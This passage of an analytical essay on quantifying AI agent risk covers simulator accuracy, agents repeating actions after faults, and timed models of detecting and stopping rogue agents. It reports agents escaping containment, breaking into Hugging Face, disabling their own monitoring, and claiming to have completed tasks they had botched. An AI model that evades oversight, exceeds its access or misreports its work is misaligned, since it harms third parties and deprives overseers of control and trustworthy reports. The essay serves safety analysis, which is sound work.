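An easier option is to have a language model imitate the office's software. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues did this in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* to test agents without touching real services. Later studies have measured how accurate such imitations are.

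In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models the history of an interaction and one further action, and asked them to predict the response. They compared each prediction with the response they got by executing the action. Across 1,632 items, GPT-6 Astra was right 49.6% of the time and the next best model 28.1%. Two models trained specifically for this task scored 14.5% and 5.2%.

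Average accuracy was 43.5% when the action changed nothing, but only 5.1% when it affected objects that it didn't name. Renaming an account may well be this kind of action, because the new name also has to appear in the directory, in search results and perhaps on old messages. Every model also did worse when the answer depended on something more than 40 turns earlier. These two drops in accuracy are hard to separate, because nearly all the items where the action affected unnamed objects were also long artificial sequences. Refusals by four Claude models also lower the averages, because they count as failures.

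The items were deliberately difficult, so a model imitating an ordinary office would be right more often. But errors add up over a long run. A simulator that was right 99% of the time would give 98 responses without a mistake in only 37% of runs.

A simulator's mistake may not be visible in its response. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) made the job easier by giving models the complete current state and the tool's source code. When an action changed nothing, the models almost always left the state unchanged. When it changed three to six values, DeepSeek-V3.2 returned exactly the right message in 76.5% of cases but the right new state in only 8.5%. The scoring may exaggerate the problem, because it requires the whole state to match, possibly including clock times that the model couldn't know. Still, a dynamic event tree continues from the saved state, so a wrong state would corrupt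 every later branch even if the message was convincing.

Developers who use simulated tools to train agents can tolerate such mistakes. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) argues that it matters little whether a simulated weather service reports the actual weather, as long as the agent learns to choose the right tool and read its output. Mistakes matter more in a risk estimate, because an error in how often a service fails or what a failure changes directly affects the result.

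### Checking the simulator against the real thing

The most direct way to check a simulated tool is to send the same request to it and to the real one. *MCP-Persona* (2026) does this for personal apps, after putting both versions in the same state so that a missing user record doesn't look like a flaw in the simulator's logic. A simulator based only on the apps' documentation gave generic error messages instead of the specific codes that the real servers return. This matters for risk analysis because an agent's recovery often depends on the error message. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduces a model trained to imitate tools and uses another language model to grade that model's responses against real ones.

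*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator can run without errors and still behave differently from the system it represents. Some researchers test realism by asking a language model to tell real environments from simulated ones. This is a poor test for risk analysis, because a simulator could pass it and still get the probabilities wrong.

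An analyst would also want to compare whole runs, for example by checking whether agents abandon tasks, ask for help and change shared data as often in the simulator as in real use. This is practical only for common outcomes. If an agent does something harmful in 1 run out of 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 real runs contain no example of it.

Human behavior is especially hard to check. In the renaming run, the agent waited but got no reply. A real colleague who received a question for Alex might have pointed out the mistake within a minute. Xu and colleagues checked the 41 tasks that involved simulated colleagues and found only one run with a role-playing error, but this doesn't show that people would have answered the same way.

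*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same customer service tasks. The simulated users varied less than the people, were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. A tree based on them could underestimate how often people catch an agent's mistakes. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Compared with real users, simulated ones made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

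A validated simulator can also go out of date. Xu and colleagues used a fixed version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play the agent's coworkers, so repeating their tests exactly requires access to that version. Changing the agent's own model can also change any of the branch probabilities. In their tests, the agent completed 8.6% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 30.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the version of the agent software also differed. After each update, an analyst could run the new model from a set of saved states to see which branch probabilities had changed.

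The results would also be misleading if the agent recognized the sandbox as a test and behaved differently there. Comparing its sandbox behavior with logs of its real work could reveal differences in common actions, but not in rare ones such as the renaming.

### Repeated actions: a branch with measured probabilities

For some narrower questions, researchers have already built simulators accurate enough to measure branch probabilities. Two studies, one by Li and one by Sah and colleagues, examine what happens when a service fails while an agent is changing something. Both use simple simulated services that record every change, so the researchers know whether an action happened once, twice or not at all.

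Li ran nine models through 25,930 episodes on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. When a service had carried out a request but its confirmation never arrived, the six strongest models checked the service's records before trying again and repeated the action in only 0.5% of cases. But when the service was still working on the request, the records didn't show it yet, and the same models repeated the action in 56% of cases. When the network delivered a request twice, the figure was 74%.

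A static event tree might include "the agent checks before retrying" as a safeguard with a single probability of success. Li's results show that this probability depends mainly on timing. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking first significantly reduced repeated actions in every setting tested, but Li proves that no amount of checking is enough if a request can be delayed indefinitely.

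The proof compares two cases. In the first, the request never arrived, so an agent that always completes its task has to send it again by some time T. In the second, the service carries out the original request long after T. The agent sees the same things in both cases until it resends the request, so it resends in both, and in the second case the action happens twice.

Waiting before checking helps only if the agent waits longer than the delay. Li tested this with a fixed delay of 90 seconds and with delays that varied from 40 seconds to 2 hours:

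| Wait before checking | Done exactly once, fixed delay | Done exactly once, varying delay | Average minutes per episode, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 |
| 1 hour | – | 84% | 49.9 |
| No added wait, but keys on every request | 91% | 92% | 0.9 |

The keys in the last row are idempotency keys, labels a service uses to recognize a repeated request so that it carries out the request only once. Over a wider set of faults, offering a key on every request reduced repeated actions from 28% to 4%. The remaining cases came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the second.

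Giving agents records to check can even make them repeat actions more often. When the services kept no records that agents could look up, agents usually asked a human operator, and they repeated actions in 13% of cases. When there were records, agents relied on them even if they were out of date, and they repeated about 30% of requests that had no key.

People may not find out in time to correct the error. In 90% of the episodes with a repeated action, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

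Sah and colleagues ran each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. In 2,880 such pairs, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the tasks in the normal runs. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. With the simplest recovery method, 53% of runs repeated an action.

That figure doesn't contradict Li's 0.5%, because the two studies measured different things. In Sah and colleagues' simplest method, a failed request triggers up to three automatic retries. Li's 0.5% is for strong models that decided for themselves what to do and were told to perform every action exactly once. When Li added automatic retries below the model, the share of episodes with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

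Sah and colleagues also varied the moment of the fault. This table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in four tasks that they could complete without a fault:

| When the fault happens | Automatic retry | Check before retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

The 26% comes entirely from one task, in which the agent could see that a new cloud service was already running and only had to redirect traffic to it. In another task, the interrupted change left a lock file that blocked all further changes, and the method could not remove it. With only four tasks, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between the rows is too large to ignore.

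An analyst could put such measurements directly into a small event tree. Suppose an agent sends ten requests, each with a 1% chance of a timeout. In 80% of timeouts the service has already carried out the request, and in 20% it is still working on it. These figures are invented, but Li's results for the strongest models supply the rest. The probability of a repeated action is then about

10 × 0.01 × (0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.56) = 0.012.

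The slow requests account for a fifth of the timeouts but 97% of the repeated actions, so the company should find out how often its services are slow before it tries to improve the agent. It might be able to get that number from its own server logs, but not from either study, because the researchers inserted the faults themselves.

This tree works because someone had already identified the fault and its possible outcomes. It would not have included the renaming, which happened while every service was working normally, as far as Wang and colleagues' account shows.

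## An AI training run stopped after two and a half hours: detection against harm

In Li's experiments, the researcher chose how long each service would be slow. An incident at OpenAI provides real delays, on the side of the people trying to stop an agent. On September 20, 2026, an agent in a training run that should have had no internet access began getting replies from an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the following times:

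| Minutes after the first successful query | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent gets through to the chatbot |
| 12 | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| 15 | A staff member acknowledges the alert |
| – | The run should stop automatically, but doesn't |
| 162 | Staff stop the run by hand |

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says the alert came "within 15 minutes" and seems to count the two and a half hours from the acknowledgement. That would move the stop to 168 minutes at most, which makes no real difference.

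The 12-minute figure may make the monitor look better than it was. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), a later review found other attempts that the monitor hadn't flagged. Forkast's articles appear to be AI-written, so this is weak evidence. If it is true, 12 minutes is the delay only for the activity that the monitor caught, and the attempts it missed are a separate problem.

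### Every safeguard but one succeeded

A static event tree for this incident would branch on whether the monitor raised an alert, whether someone acknowledged it, whether the run stopped automatically and, if not, whether someone stopped it by hand. All of these happened except the automatic stop, so the sequence ends in "run stopped". The tree doesn't represent how long the manual stop took, so the sequence would end the same way whether it took five minutes or five days.

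The same problem affects any success rate that an analyst takes from past incidents. Every training run ends sooner or later, so if "stopped" has no time limit, the manual stop will appear to work nearly 100% of the time. The analyst could use "stopped before any harm" instead, but estimating that probability requires a model of the race between the stop and the harm.

### Modeling the race

The time to a stop, T, has three parts:

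T = detection time + decision time + stopping time.

Detection took 12 minutes. The published times don't show when staff decided to stop the run, so the other 150 minutes cover both the decision and the stop. An acknowledgement shows only that someone had seen the alert.

Suppose harm comes at random at a constant rate, after ten hours on average (an illustrative figure). The probability that it comes before a stop at T minutes is 1 − e^(−T/600). The chance of harm is 2% if the run stops at the moment of the alert and 24% if it stops at 162 minutes.

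For its most serious alerts, OpenAI already had a rule that should have led to a much earlier stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, says responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive. If the September alert was one of these and paged someone at once, the deadline was minute 42. Stopping then would have left a 7% chance of harm.

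Nobody knows the true average time to harm, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Average time to harm | Stop at 12 minutes | Stop at 42 minutes | Stop at 162 minutes | Stop after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18% | 50% | 93% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 hours | 2.0% | 6.8% | 24% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 hours | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 81% |

In the model, responding faster to the alert would have reduced the chance of harm far more than detecting the problem sooner. With a ten-hour average, instant detection would have reduced the chance of harm only from 24% to 22%, because the remaining 150 minutes would still have passed. Stopping the run as soon as someone acknowledged the alert would have reduced it to 2.5%.

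### When the delays vary

The calculation so far uses fixed delays, but the next incident will have different ones. If each delay has a constant rate and they are independent, the probability that the agent does no harm before the stop is a product with one factor per stage. For a stage with an average length of m minutes, the factor is 1/(1 + m/600). With averages of 12, 3 and 147 minutes, the chance of harm is

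1 − 0.980 × 0.995 × 0.803 = 0.22.

This is slightly lower than the 24% for fixed delays with the same total because, under a constant rate of harm, the incidents that staff end early reduce the risk by more than the long ones increase it.

Variation in the response time has the opposite effect if the harm takes a fixed time. Suppose the agent needs exactly three hours to finish copying a private dataset. A response that always takes 162 minutes always finishes in time. If the response takes 162 minutes on average but varies as above, it finishes too late 33% of the time. An analyst therefore needs to know the average and spread of the response times, and whether the harm has a minimum duration.

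### Harm that comes before any alert

Some kinds of harm happen before anyone can respond. If the unwanted event is "information leaves the test environment", it had happened by the agent's first successful query, 12 minutes before the alert, so deciding or stopping faster could not have prevented it.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes sending a message, moving money and deleting data as irreversible. It recommends layers of controls that act before an action, during it and across several steps. If the harm is complete as soon as the action is, only a control that acts before the action can prevent it. The speed of detection matters when the harm takes longer, such as when an agent uses its internet access to break into a system.

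Some harm also accumulates instead of happening once. If the agent leaked information at a constant rate, it would leak 13.5 times as much before a stop at 162 minutes as before one at 12 minutes. A model with a single harmful event would not represent this accumulation.

### The manual stop as a standby

The automatic stop is the main part and the staff are its standby, so a spare gate seems a natural way to model them. Suppose the automatic stop fails in 10% of incidents, and staff never stop the run in 5% of those. The gate then fails with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

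On September 20 the standby worked, so the gate would not have failed. The usual spare gate, like the one for the automated car's fallback path, switches over in no time, and the two and a half hours disappear from the model. Putting them back changes the answer considerably. If harm takes ten hours on average and is certain when nobody stops the run, its probability is

0.9 × 0.0198 + 0.095 × 0.237 + 0.005 = 0.045.

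The first term covers runs that stop automatically at minute 12, the second covers runs that staff stop at minute 162, and the third covers runs that nobody stops. The total is nine times the spare gate's figure, and late manual stops account for half of it. Stopping runs manually 30 minutes after the alert would lower the total to 2.9%. Halving the failure rate of the automatic stop would lower it only to 3.3%.

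The spare gate also represents the switch to the standby as automatic. With a human standby, someone has to notice that the main part has failed. People who have seen an alert and expect the run to stop by itself may turn to other work. I don't know whether that happened at OpenAI, but it would be easy to guard against by sending a second page if the run is still going five minutes after the alert.

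### A stop mechanism that was already broken

A priority-AND gate can represent a different part of the incident, much as it did for NASA's power switch. Its left input is "the automatic stop breaks" and its right input is "the agent gets online".

The dangerous order is easy to overlook because a broken stop mechanism has no visible effect until someone needs it. If it breaks at a constant rate λ and engineers test it at intervals of length τ, repairing it if necessary, the average share of time it spends broken is

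1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ).

A mechanism that breaks once in 1,000 days on average has a 1.5% chance of already being broken when it is needed if it is tested monthly, and a 16% chance if it is tested yearly. The chance that it breaks in the 12 minutes between the agent's first query and the alert is about 8 in a million. Stan reports that two days before the incident, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Given these failure rates, regular checks could matter as much as having the switch.

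The formula doesn't cover a mechanism that never worked for this type of run. That would be a design fault, and a single realistic test should reveal it.

### Adding the delays

Neither a priority-AND gate nor a sequence enforcer supplies the delays. A priority-AND gate can determine whether the agent did harm before the stop, but only if the model already gives a time for each. A sequence enforcer could put detection, decision and stopping in order, but the tree would then show three successes as failures.

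A Petri net with timed transitions does this more naturally. One token starts in the place "online, no alert", and timed transitions move it to "alert", "acknowledged" and finally "stopped". A second token starts in "no harm yet", and another timed transition can move it to "harm". An inhibitor arc from "stopped" blocks the transition to "harm", so the agent can do no more harm once the run has ended. The automatic stop is an immediate transition from "alert" to "stopped" that works in, say, 90% of cases.

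OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a fixed delay. If the program allows only constant rates, a delay that averages 30 minutes lasts more than an hour 14% of the time, so the modeled response would break the rule far more often than a disciplined team does. Simulating the net with a fixed delay avoids this problem.

The net also has to show how many copies of the model must stop. Stan relays experts' warning that large models run across many data centers built to avoid single points of failure. This redundancy also makes the service harder to shut down. The stop is complete only when the last copy stops, so it is an AND gate. If each site takes ten minutes on average to shut down, at a constant rate, the last of ten sites stops after an average of 29 minutes, and the last of a hundred after 52.

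### July: detection took the longest

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and most of the delay came before the alert. Reuters reported that the agent responsible had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed, as Moon (2026) notes in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. OpenAI said that the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies", according to The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* (2026). But the timeline that OpenAI published a month later doesn't make the delay any shorter. Its security alert came on July 19, and the time before that depends on where the clock starts:

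| Starting point | Date | Days until the alert |
|---|---|---|
| First note from one agent to others | May 12 | 68 |
| First unintended internet access | May 26 | 54 |
| Internet access regained after repairs | July 8 | 11 |
| First break-in to Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | 8 |

An analyst modeling whether detection comes before harm at Hugging Face should probably start the clock on July 8. The agents did serious harm after three days, and the alert came after eleven. That start date is debatable, though, because Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents were already looking for weaknesses at the company in May.

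An OpenAI team saw an agent with unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant this was. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or didn't act on. If "detected" means that someone at OpenAI had seen the behavior, detection came about six weeks before the break-in, while the decision to stop came only after it.

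The July 5 response shows why a model of failures should not always end at a stop. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the affected system and removed the agents' access, and the evaluations resumed. The agents had internet access again by July 8, the day OpenAI says the rebuild was completed. In the three-state chain for agents, the system returned to "clean" but the probability of contamination stayed the same. In September, OpenAI decided not to resume training the AI model at all.

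Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on July 16. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A model that includes only the developer's monitors would leave out detection by the victim, which came first here.

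The agents kept going after the alert. OpenAI's timeline for July 19 lists the alert, then the agents gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters, and then staff starting to stop the evaluations. The entries have no times of day, so we can't tell whether minutes or hours separated them.

OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' written reasoning on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, even a stop as slow as the one in September would have come in time. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from this incident, so they would probably do worse on an unfamiliar one.

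### What two incidents can't establish

One detection took 12 minutes and the other took a week, by Reuters' figure, which is 840 times as long. If both detections had the same constant rate, the delays would differ by at least this factor only about 1 time in 420. The delays more likely came from different systems, since the monitors were off in July and OpenAI required them in September, so an average of the two would not describe either system.

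An analyst who assumed a single constant rate anyway would get an average of 3.5 days, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 29 days. Estimating the average to within a factor of two would take about eight incidents, and estimating it to within 10% would take 384. All of them would have to come from one unchanged system, but OpenAI changed its safeguards after each of these incidents. The length of the tail, which determines how often a response comes far too late, is even harder to estimate.

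*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of other incidents and that the September episode may not be the full extent of the latest lapses. But public accounts often give only the dates of an incident and its disclosure, which set only an upper limit on how long detection took. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) includes two such cases. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to a police website on July 18, and the company disclosed it 83 days later. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics portal on June 18, and the public learned of it after 98 days.

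The slowest detections are the most likely to be missing from a company's record. Anthropic found three break-ins by its models only after it reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs. A company that never does such a review has no slow detections to report, so its record looks better than it should.

Developers can collect better data by running tests. OpenAI says it is investing in continuous tests of its isolation against simulated attacks. These tests begin with the attack, unlike drills that begin with an alert, so the company could time detection as well as the response. Within months it could have hundreds of complete sets of times, showing how quickly it stops known kinds of attack. The time to harm would still be a guess, because a safe test can't let the agent finish.

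### When the agent affects its own monitoring

The models above treat the response as independent of the agent, but agents can weaken the systems that monitor them, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported in October. Suppose that in 5% of incidents the agent weakens its monitoring so that no alert comes and harm is certain. With a ten-hour average time to harm, the probability of harm rises from 24% to 27% if staff otherwise stop the run at minute 162. Dependence matters most for a developer whose response is already fast. If the run otherwise stops at minute 12, the probability more than triples, from 2.0% to 6.9%.

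In a dynamic fault tree, this is a functional dependency from the agent's failure to the monitor's. A developer could weaken it, for example by having a separate computer end the run if ten minutes pass without a signal that the monitor is working. In the 5% of incidents without an alert, the agent would then have at most ten minutes after disabling the monitor, and the chance of harm would fall from 100% to 1.7%. This works only if the agent can't send the signal itself.
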